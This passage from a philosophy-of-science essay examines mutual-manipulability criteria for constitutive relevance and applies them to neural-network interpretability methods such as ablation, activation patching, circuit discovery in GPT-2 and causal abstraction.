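Craver and colleagues present MIE as sufficient but not necessary, because it misses some components. A kidney fails CR1i if the other kidney compensates for its removal. A bicycle's bottom bracket passes CR1i, but top-down experiments do not detect it, and it fails CR1e because nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating the bracket. Craver and colleagues hold that every mechanism relies on stable structures like the bracket. In the worm, one example is the neurotransmitter's molecular structure, which the neuron's signal does not alter. Researchers have to use other evidence, such as timing, anatomy or patterns of correlation, to identify the components that MIE misses.

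The kidney is the better example for Craver and colleagues, because it lies on the causal path and only the backup hides its contribution. The bracket is harder to place, since nothing the rider does to the pedals affects it. Craver and colleagues say it is between pedalling and moving because it is part of an event that lies between them, the spindle's turning in its housing. But Harinen excludes a bicycle's mudguard from the braking mechanism because squeezing the brake lever does not loosen it, even though a loose mudguard can affect the braking by blocking the calipers. The bracket likewise affects the output without responding to the input. One could reply that brakes work without a mudguard whereas a bicycle doesn't move without a bracket, but word-stem completion needs a heart in the same way.

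### What "between" means

Baumgartner and Casini object that MIE gives up both of MM's main aims, which were to distinguish constitution from causation and to separate constituents from everything else. Tapping the worm's head changes the input to the reversal but not the relation between input and output, which is now supposed to be the phenomenon. Changing that relation would take something like rewiring the worm's brain. Only causal links between separate events remain, so constitutive explanation becomes a kind of causal explanation. And because MIE states only a sufficient condition, it never implies that something is *not* a constituent, even if that thing, like a car's ashtray, fails every experiment.

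The charge about causation is largely right. Causal facts and the choice of endpoints now settle whether a part is relevant, although part and whole are still not cause and effect, since a neuron's firing doesn't cause the process it is a stage of. The charge about exclusion holds for MIE but not for the betweenness thesis, which implies that anything off the path is irrelevant. Baumgartner and Casini reply that the thesis is unclear. They find three readings of "between" and argue that none fits with MIE.

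On the *path* reading, φ is between ψin and ψout if causal arrows run from ψin to φ and from φ to ψout. CR2* establishes the first arrow and either bottom-up experiment establishes the second, so MIE's other requirements, the second bottom-up experiment and Matching, are redundant. On this reading, ALML's firing is also between the hair's touch and the neuron's death, since both arrows exist.

The stricter *process* reading requires a value of φ to be both an effect of ψin and a cause of ψout under some single set of background conditions. This requirement would explain why Craver and colleagues added Matching. Baumgartner and Casini reply with a counterexample in which φ meets every condition of MIE even though no influence ever passes through it.

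In the counterexample, two paths lead from ψin to ψout, one through φ and one through another variable, ω. A background variable takes one of three values, δ₁, δ₂ or δ₃, and every other variable is either on or off. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the rules are:

- ω = ψin
- φ = δ₁ ∨ (δ₃ ∧ ψin)
- ψout = (δ₁ ∧ ω ∧ φ) ∨ (δ₂ ∧ φ) ∨ (δ₃ ∧ ω)

Suppose a researcher happens to run the inhibitory experiment in context δ₁, where φ is on whatever ψin does. Turning ψin on turns ω on, and because φ is on too, ψout comes on. Turning φ off then turns ψout off, as CR1i requires. The researcher runs the excitatory experiment in δ₂, where φ is normally off and ψout depends on φ alone. Stimulating φ turns ψout on, as CR1e requires. The researcher runs the top-down experiment in δ₃, where turning ψin on turns on both φ and ω, and ω turns on ψout. The researcher therefore detects φ and ψout together, as CR2*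 requires. The active value of φ is the same in all three experiments, so Matching also holds.

| Context | Does ψin affect φ? | Does φ affect ψout? | Experiment run there |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₁ | no | yes | CR1i |
| δ₂ | no | yes | CR1e |
| δ₃ | yes | no | CR2* |

Influence can pass through φ only if both answers are "yes" in the same context, and they never are. Baumgartner and Casini point out that a standard causal test gives the right result. Varying ψin while holding ω fixed does not change ψout in any context. But if φ is held off instead, ψin still changes ψout in δ₃, by way of ω. So ω is a constituent on the process reading, and MIE wrongly counts φ as one too.

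The counterexample works, but it depends on running the experiments in different contexts, because there is no single context in which all three succeed. Requiring the background to match, as well as the values of φ, would exclude it. If, in a single context, φ is on when ψin is on and off when ψin is off, and turning φ off while ψin stays on turns ψout off, then some influence passes through φ. But this requirement is hard to check. An experimenter who has removed ALML from a worm can't then record from it, and so has to assume that two worms, or one worm at two times, are alike in every relevant respect.

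The bracket suggests a *modulation* reading, on which a constituent either lies on the path or affects how the path operates. Oxygen modulates a forest fire in this sense, because a burning match starts the fire only if oxygen is present. But the match does not cause the oxygen to be present, and Baumgartner and Casini deny that something the input does not affect can be causally between input and output. This reading also makes gravity, air temperature and road friction constituents of cycling. Requiring standing conditions to be parts of the bicycle would exclude them, but MIE has no such clause, and Baumgartner and Casini argue that adding one would bring back the source of MM's problems.

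That last step seems too quick, because the impossibility argument was about interventions on ψ, and a clause about the parts of the bicycle would not require such interventions. The clause does have other problems. Some mechanisms, such as the erosion of a riverbank, belong to no definite object, and the heart would again count as a constituent of word-stem completion, since it is part of the person. Craver and colleagues could avoid these problems by agreeing with NDC that the bracket is not a constituent.

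### Tools and the boundary of the mind

MIE does not identify non-constituents, which matters in the dispute over extended cognition, the view that tools such as notebooks can be parts of a person's thinking as well as causes of it. Philosophers had already tried to use MM to separate the constituents of a cognitive system from mere causal influences on it, and *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* examines that use. Several have since turned to MIE. Baumgartner and Casini cite Smart's (2022) argument that, under MIE, a wearable holographic device and its holograms are constituents of a person's predicting a protein's structure. They also cite Gillett and colleagues (2022), who urge both sides of the dispute to apply the criterion to further cases.

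Suppose a student multiplies two large numbers on paper. ψin is the question, ψout is the answer, and φ is the appearance of the intermediate digits on the page. If someone takes the paper away, the student gets the answer wrong. If someone writes out the same digits for the student, the student reads off the answer. When the student works alone, the digits appear and the answer follows. Under MIE, the writing is therefore a constituent of the calculation. A critic of extended cognition would say that the paper only helps to cause the student's thinking. Under MIE, no experiment could support the critic, because a failed test proves nothing. As Baumgartner and Casini argue, the criterion can't settle such a dispute, since it can only support one side.

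A positive result is not neutral either, because it depends on the endpoints. The student's paper lies on the causal path from the question to the answer, but not on the path from seeing two written digits to adding them mentally. The two sides disagree about which of these processes is the cognitive one, and researchers can apply MIE only after choosing between them.

### Levels and inference

Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, agrees that MIE reduces constitution to causal mediation but does not consider this a loss. Şerban uses experiments on the action potential, the electrical pulse by which neurons signal, to argue that research meeting MIE's formal requirements establishes mediation and needs no constitutive interpretation. Şerban attributes the power of mechanistic explanations to sophisticated methods for studying causal structure at several scales rather than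 to a special non-causal relation.

Kistler thinks the reduction eliminates levels. Craver and colleagues analyze the worm's reversal as a chain of neural activities between a touch and a movement. Each activity is itself a mechanism with an input and an output, so we can replace it with a chain of molecular activities. Repeating this leaves one long chain at the bottom level, and "neuron firing" and "worm reversing" become labels for stretches of it. Kistler calls this mechanistic nihilism and objects that there may be no bottom level and that the concept of causation may not apply to fundamental physics. The view also fits badly with a science in which people touch and observe whole worms.

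The argument does not justify its step from identity to elimination. Craver and colleagues say that the ψ-ing *is* the organised collection of component activities, and if the collection is real, so is the ψ-ing. But betweenness does not explain the grouping, because any two points on the chain mark out a stretch with an input and an output, including a stretch that starts halfway through one neuron's firing and ends halfway through the next. Something else has to explain why the whole firing of a neuron is a better unit.

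Kistler's own proposal restores levels in two steps. The experimenter first builds a separate causal model for each candidate, using interventions suited to its level, such as a probe about the size of the worm's head for the worm and an electrode for the neuron. The experimenter then combines these models and adds constitution relations, chiefly because the part lies inside the whole and acts between the whole's input and output. This represents levels explicitly but revives earlier problems. Leuridan's bacterium lies inside its host and may pass all the causal tests, so it could wrongly count as a component. And since Kistler makes success in the experiments necessary for constitution, one kidney is wrongly excluded when the other is working.

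Aizawa, replying to Kistler, asks what MIE is for. If it only states conditions sufficient for establishing constitution, a mismatch with scientific practice is no objection, but then it is unclear why philosophers of science should care about it. If it states conditions that scientists actually use, Kistler's objection applies. Aizawa argues that scientists often rely on abduction instead, as Barlow did with the ganglion cells of the retina. In one experiment, Hodgkin and Huxley held an axon's voltage at a chosen level, first with sodium in the surrounding solution, then without it, then with it again. The early current flowed inward, then outward, then inward again. They inferred that the membrane had become permeable to sodium, which then moved down its concentration gradient.

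Aizawa says that this experiment stayed on one level and was neither top-down nor bottom-up. That is debatable, because removing the sodium outside the axon prevents the inflow, much as CR1i requires. Hodgkin and Huxley could not directly measure the movement of sodium, which CR2* requires, so they relied on abduction instead. Craver and colleagues can accept this, since they allow other evidence for constitution. Unlike MIE, abduction can also support exclusion, as in the case of the fuzzy dice.

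## What ablation and patching show about neural-network circuits

Researchers who study artificial neural networks can record every number a network computes and overwrite any of them, so they rarely face the difficulty that Hodgkin and Huxley had with sodium. Many use this access to look for circuits. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph. Its nodes are components, such as neurons or attention heads (units that move information from one word of a text to another), and its edges are the paths information takes between them. Anyone who claims to have found the circuit for a behaviour has to separate the components that belong to it from those that merely happen to be active, which is the same problem that MM addresses in neuroscience.

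### Three experiments on a network

A component's activation is the set of numbers it outputs on a given input. Ablation removes the component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on some other input. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a language model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". A researcher stores the activations from the France prompt, then runs the Germany prompt and overwrites one component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris", the component carries information that affects the answer.

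Let ψin be the prompt that sets the task, φ the component's activity and ψout the model's answer. The experiments then line up with the three in MIE:

| Experiment on the network | Condition | Counterpart in the worm |
|---|---|---|
| Run the task prompt with the component ablated and measure the answer | CR1i | Remove ALML, tap the head, watch for a reversal |
| Run a different prompt with the component's task activation patched in and measure the answer | CR1e | Stimulate ALML without a tap, watch for a reversal |
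| Run the task prompt and record the component | CR2* | Tap the head, record from ALML |

This matching is a reconstruction. Philosophers who write about interpretability mostly appeal to mechanistic explanation in general, and none of the following arguments depends on MM. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, urge researchers to study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by breaking them into functional parts and manipulating those parts. Millière and Buckner connect ablation and patching to Woodward's theory of causation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, hold that the field seeks what philosophers of science call mechanistic explanations.

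The top-down experiment rules out very few components, because almost every component's activation changes when the prompt changes. Millière and Buckner make a similar point about probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a property of the input from a network's activations. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, although the pond doesn't use it. A successful probe, like a scan that shows increased blood flow, provides only top-down evidence.

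Nearly every component also lies on some path from the prompt to the answer, so causal betweenness alone would put most of the network into every circuit. In practice researchers set a threshold, so the size of a circuit depends partly on the number they pick. Barez and colleagues describe an automated method, ACDC, that works backwards from the output, patches each edge in turn and deletes it if the effect on a performance score falls below a chosen value. MM has no such threshold, because it requires only *some* change.

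### The indirect-object circuit and its backup heads

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads. The circuit, which is still a standard example, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". The researchers measured how much higher the model scored "Mary" than "John". Starting from the output, they patched individual routes through the network to find the heads that directly affected this difference, then the heads that affected those, and so on.

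Wang and colleagues arrived at a circuit of 26 heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and a third group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. But when the researchers ablated the name movers, the model still did the task nearly as well. Eight other heads, which had contributed little before, copied the name instead. The researchers called these backup name movers and included them in the 26.

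To see how much this kind of compensation can hide, suppose a model scores 4 on a task, with head A contributing 3 and the rest of the network 1. Head B normally contributes nothing, but it makes up 90% of any shortfall in A's contribution.

| Heads ablated | A | B | Rest | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | |
| A | 0 | 2.7 | 1 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
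| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Ablating A alone reveals only a tenth of its contribution, and if B made up the whole shortfall, ablating A would not change the score. The kidney case is similar, but a surgeon who removes one kidney can't keep the other at its usual workload, whereas a researcher can ablate A while holding B at its usual value of 0. The score then falls by the full 3.

On the sufficient-only reading of MM, a null ablation result does not show that a component is irrelevant. Irrelevance requires both kinds of manipulation to fail, and A is active when the model does the task. A different bottom-up manipulation might also succeed where this one failed. The null result does show that the network can produce the behaviour without A, on these prompts and with this replacement value. That is useful for shrinking the network, but it doesn't establish how the intact network works.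 Anyone who treats MM as a requirement for membership and relies on single ablations would wrongly exclude A if the rest of the network fully compensated for its loss.

Head B is harder to classify because ablating it in the intact network changes nothing. Forcing its contribution up to 2.7 while A is working would raise the score to 6.7, so an excitatory experiment succeeds, but B never reaches that value in normal runs, so the experiment violates Matching. Once A is disabled, B passes every test. Whether a backup head belongs to the circuit therefore depends on whether the phenomenon is the intact network's performance or its ability to perform when damaged. NDC considers causes that act only when A is disabled, so it would count B too, as it counts both kidneys.

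### Does ablation keep activations in their normal range?

The usual forms of ablation differ in how well they satisfy Matching, the requirement that φ be alike in the bottom-up and top-down experiments.

Zero ablation is the most doubtful kind of ablation. A head may never output zero in a normal run, and training has adjusted the later layers to its usual outputs. Setting its output to zero then resembles stopping blood flow to the brain, and a collapse in performance shows little about the head's role in the task. Mean ablation stays closer to normal, but a component may never output its mean value. If a head outputs +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, its mean is 0, which it never outputs.

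Resampled ablation replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another prompt, so the component does take that value in normal operation. If the other prompt doesn't pose the task, the experiment resembles preventing the *increase* in blood flow, which is the comparison Craver needed. But the other activations still come from the original prompt, and the network might never produce that combination without intervention. Matching doesn't exclude this, because it compares only the values of φ. Matching is also hard to apply to activations with hundreds of dimensions, since each number can be in its normal range while the whole pattern is unlike any that occurs.

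Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, recount a dispute about this kind of problem. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that some patching experiments can change a network's answer by activating pathways that are dormant in normal runs. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the resulting explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the model. This reply works if the aim is control, but it doesn't establish constitutive relevance, because Matching rules out evidence from an activity that never occurs when the model does the task normally.

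Researchers can rule out shifts of context, like the one in Baumgartner and Casini's counterexample to MIE, more easily in networks than in worms. An interpretability researcher can rerun the same prompt through the same weights, so the ablated run and the recorded run differ only in the ablation. The excitatory experiment needs a different prompt, but the two prompts can differ by a single name.

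### Several circuits for one behaviour

Bottom-up experiments can also test a whole circuit. Barez and colleagues call a circuit causally necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and causally sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when every edge outside it carries activations from a different input. They report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. Méloux and colleagues found that more than one circuit can be perfectly sufficient for the same behaviour.

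Researchers trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit and run each one on its own, with all other neurons and connections removed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

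As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found in this way rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are still toy models, but the results put the burden of proof on anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear at scale.

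The count of 85 probably overstates the disagreement, because a circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection are counted as two different circuits. But choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments.

MIE tests components one at a time in the intact network, so it does not require choosing among the 85 circuits. Running a circuit alone shows that it *could* produce the behaviour, but not whether the intact network produces it that way. If neurons from several circuits pass MIE, they are all constitutively relevant, and the natural conclusion is that the network has one mechanism with redundant parts.

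Many of the 85 circuits would not qualify under NDC, which requires a set that every cause of the output must affect. Suppose a circuit omits a neuron in the second hidden layer that feeds the output. Changing that neuron's activation can change the output without changing any hidden neuron in the circuit, so the circuit fails the requirement. NDC allows several minimal sets, but the members of all of them count as constituents under it, so the sets are not rivals.

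Neither theory can choose among the hundreds of interpretations of a single circuit, because those interpretations include the same neurons and differ in what they take the neurons to compute. Kästner and Crook describe an experiment that tests one such interpretation. Researchers writing for the online journal *Distill* had traced how about 50,000 parameters in the first five layers of an image classifier detect curves. One of them then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same algorithm, and the new network responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test. Similar responses alone would show only that the algorithm is sufficient to produce them, and other algorithms may be too. But the researchers had also traced the original network's connections, which strengthens the case that it uses this algorithm.

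Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. They point out that biologists study the same organism as organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to explain. This reconciles explanations that serve different purposes or describe different levels, but not the XOR explanations, because Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the kind of simplification fixed. As Méloux and colleagues note, one could still reply that an explanation only has to support prediction and control, in which case several may be good enough.

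### Causal abstraction

Some researchers use a different formal standard, causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm. They write the algorithm as a small causal model, match each variable to a group of neurons, and specify which activations correspond to which values. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if interventions on matched variables and neurons always have matching results.

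For example, one algorithm for XOR computes OR (at least one input is 1) and NAND (not both inputs are 1), and outputs 1 if both results are 1. On the inputs 0 and 0, OR is 0 and NAND is 1, so the output is 0. On the inputs 1 and 0, OR is 1. A researcher runs the network on 0 and 0, but replaces the activations of the neurons matched to OR with those from the run on 1 and 0. If the network implements the algorithm, it should now output 1, because OR and NAND are both 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

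This standard is stricter than MM because each swap must produce a specific predicted output, whereas MM requires only some change. It also avoids the impossibility argument. Setting the algorithm's OR variable means setting the neurons matched to it, so nobody needs an intervention that affects the parts only through the whole. Millière and Buckner present this standard as a way to unify the intervention methods.

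A perfect accuracy score doesn't show that an explanation is unique either. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for XOR on their small network and found 159 perfectly accurate ways of matching them to its neurons, including some for each algorithm. They add that the score only partly implements causal abstraction, which also requires an account of the states that the explanation leaves out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical standards for the field, makes the related point that a high score for one hypothesis doesn't rule out an equally high score for an incompatible one. If the rules for matching activations to variables are very flexible, the score can be high even when the network doesn't implement the algorithm.

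### Random networks and overstated claims

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper reports a similar result for the language model BERT with entirely random weights. A probe on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews predicted with non-trivial accuracy whether each was positive or negative, although the network had learned nothing.

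Components of a random network could also pass the tests in MM, since their activations depend on the input and changing them changes the output. These components do belong to the mechanism of whatever the random network does, but it would be a mistake to describe that as judging sentiment. MM takes the description of the phenomenon as given, so applying it can't correct this mistake. The paper's remedy is to repeat the analysis on networks with randomised weights and check that the trained network's result stands out. Twenty such networks can be enough, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

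Researchers can also overstate what a sound experiment shows. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They graded both the evidence and the wording on a scale from correlation, through the effects of interventions, to counterfactuals about particular cases. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. Papers commonly reported a patching result as the discovery of "the circuit" for a behaviour. To grade the wording, the study relied on verbs such as "encodes", which researchers often use loosely, so the figure measures how easily readers could be misled, not how many findings are wrong.

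Joshi and colleagues argue that patching can show that a component is sufficient to shift the answer, but not that it is necessary or that no other component could do the same. They treat necessity as a counterfactual question about whether the answer to a particular prompt would have been different without the component. A researcher can rerun the prompt with the component ablated, but they point out that the researcher must first decide what to hold fixed. In the two-head example, ablating A lowers the score by 0.3 if B is free to respond and by 3 if B is held at its usual value. Both numbers are correct, so the statement that A is necessary means little unless the researcher specifies whether B was held fixed.
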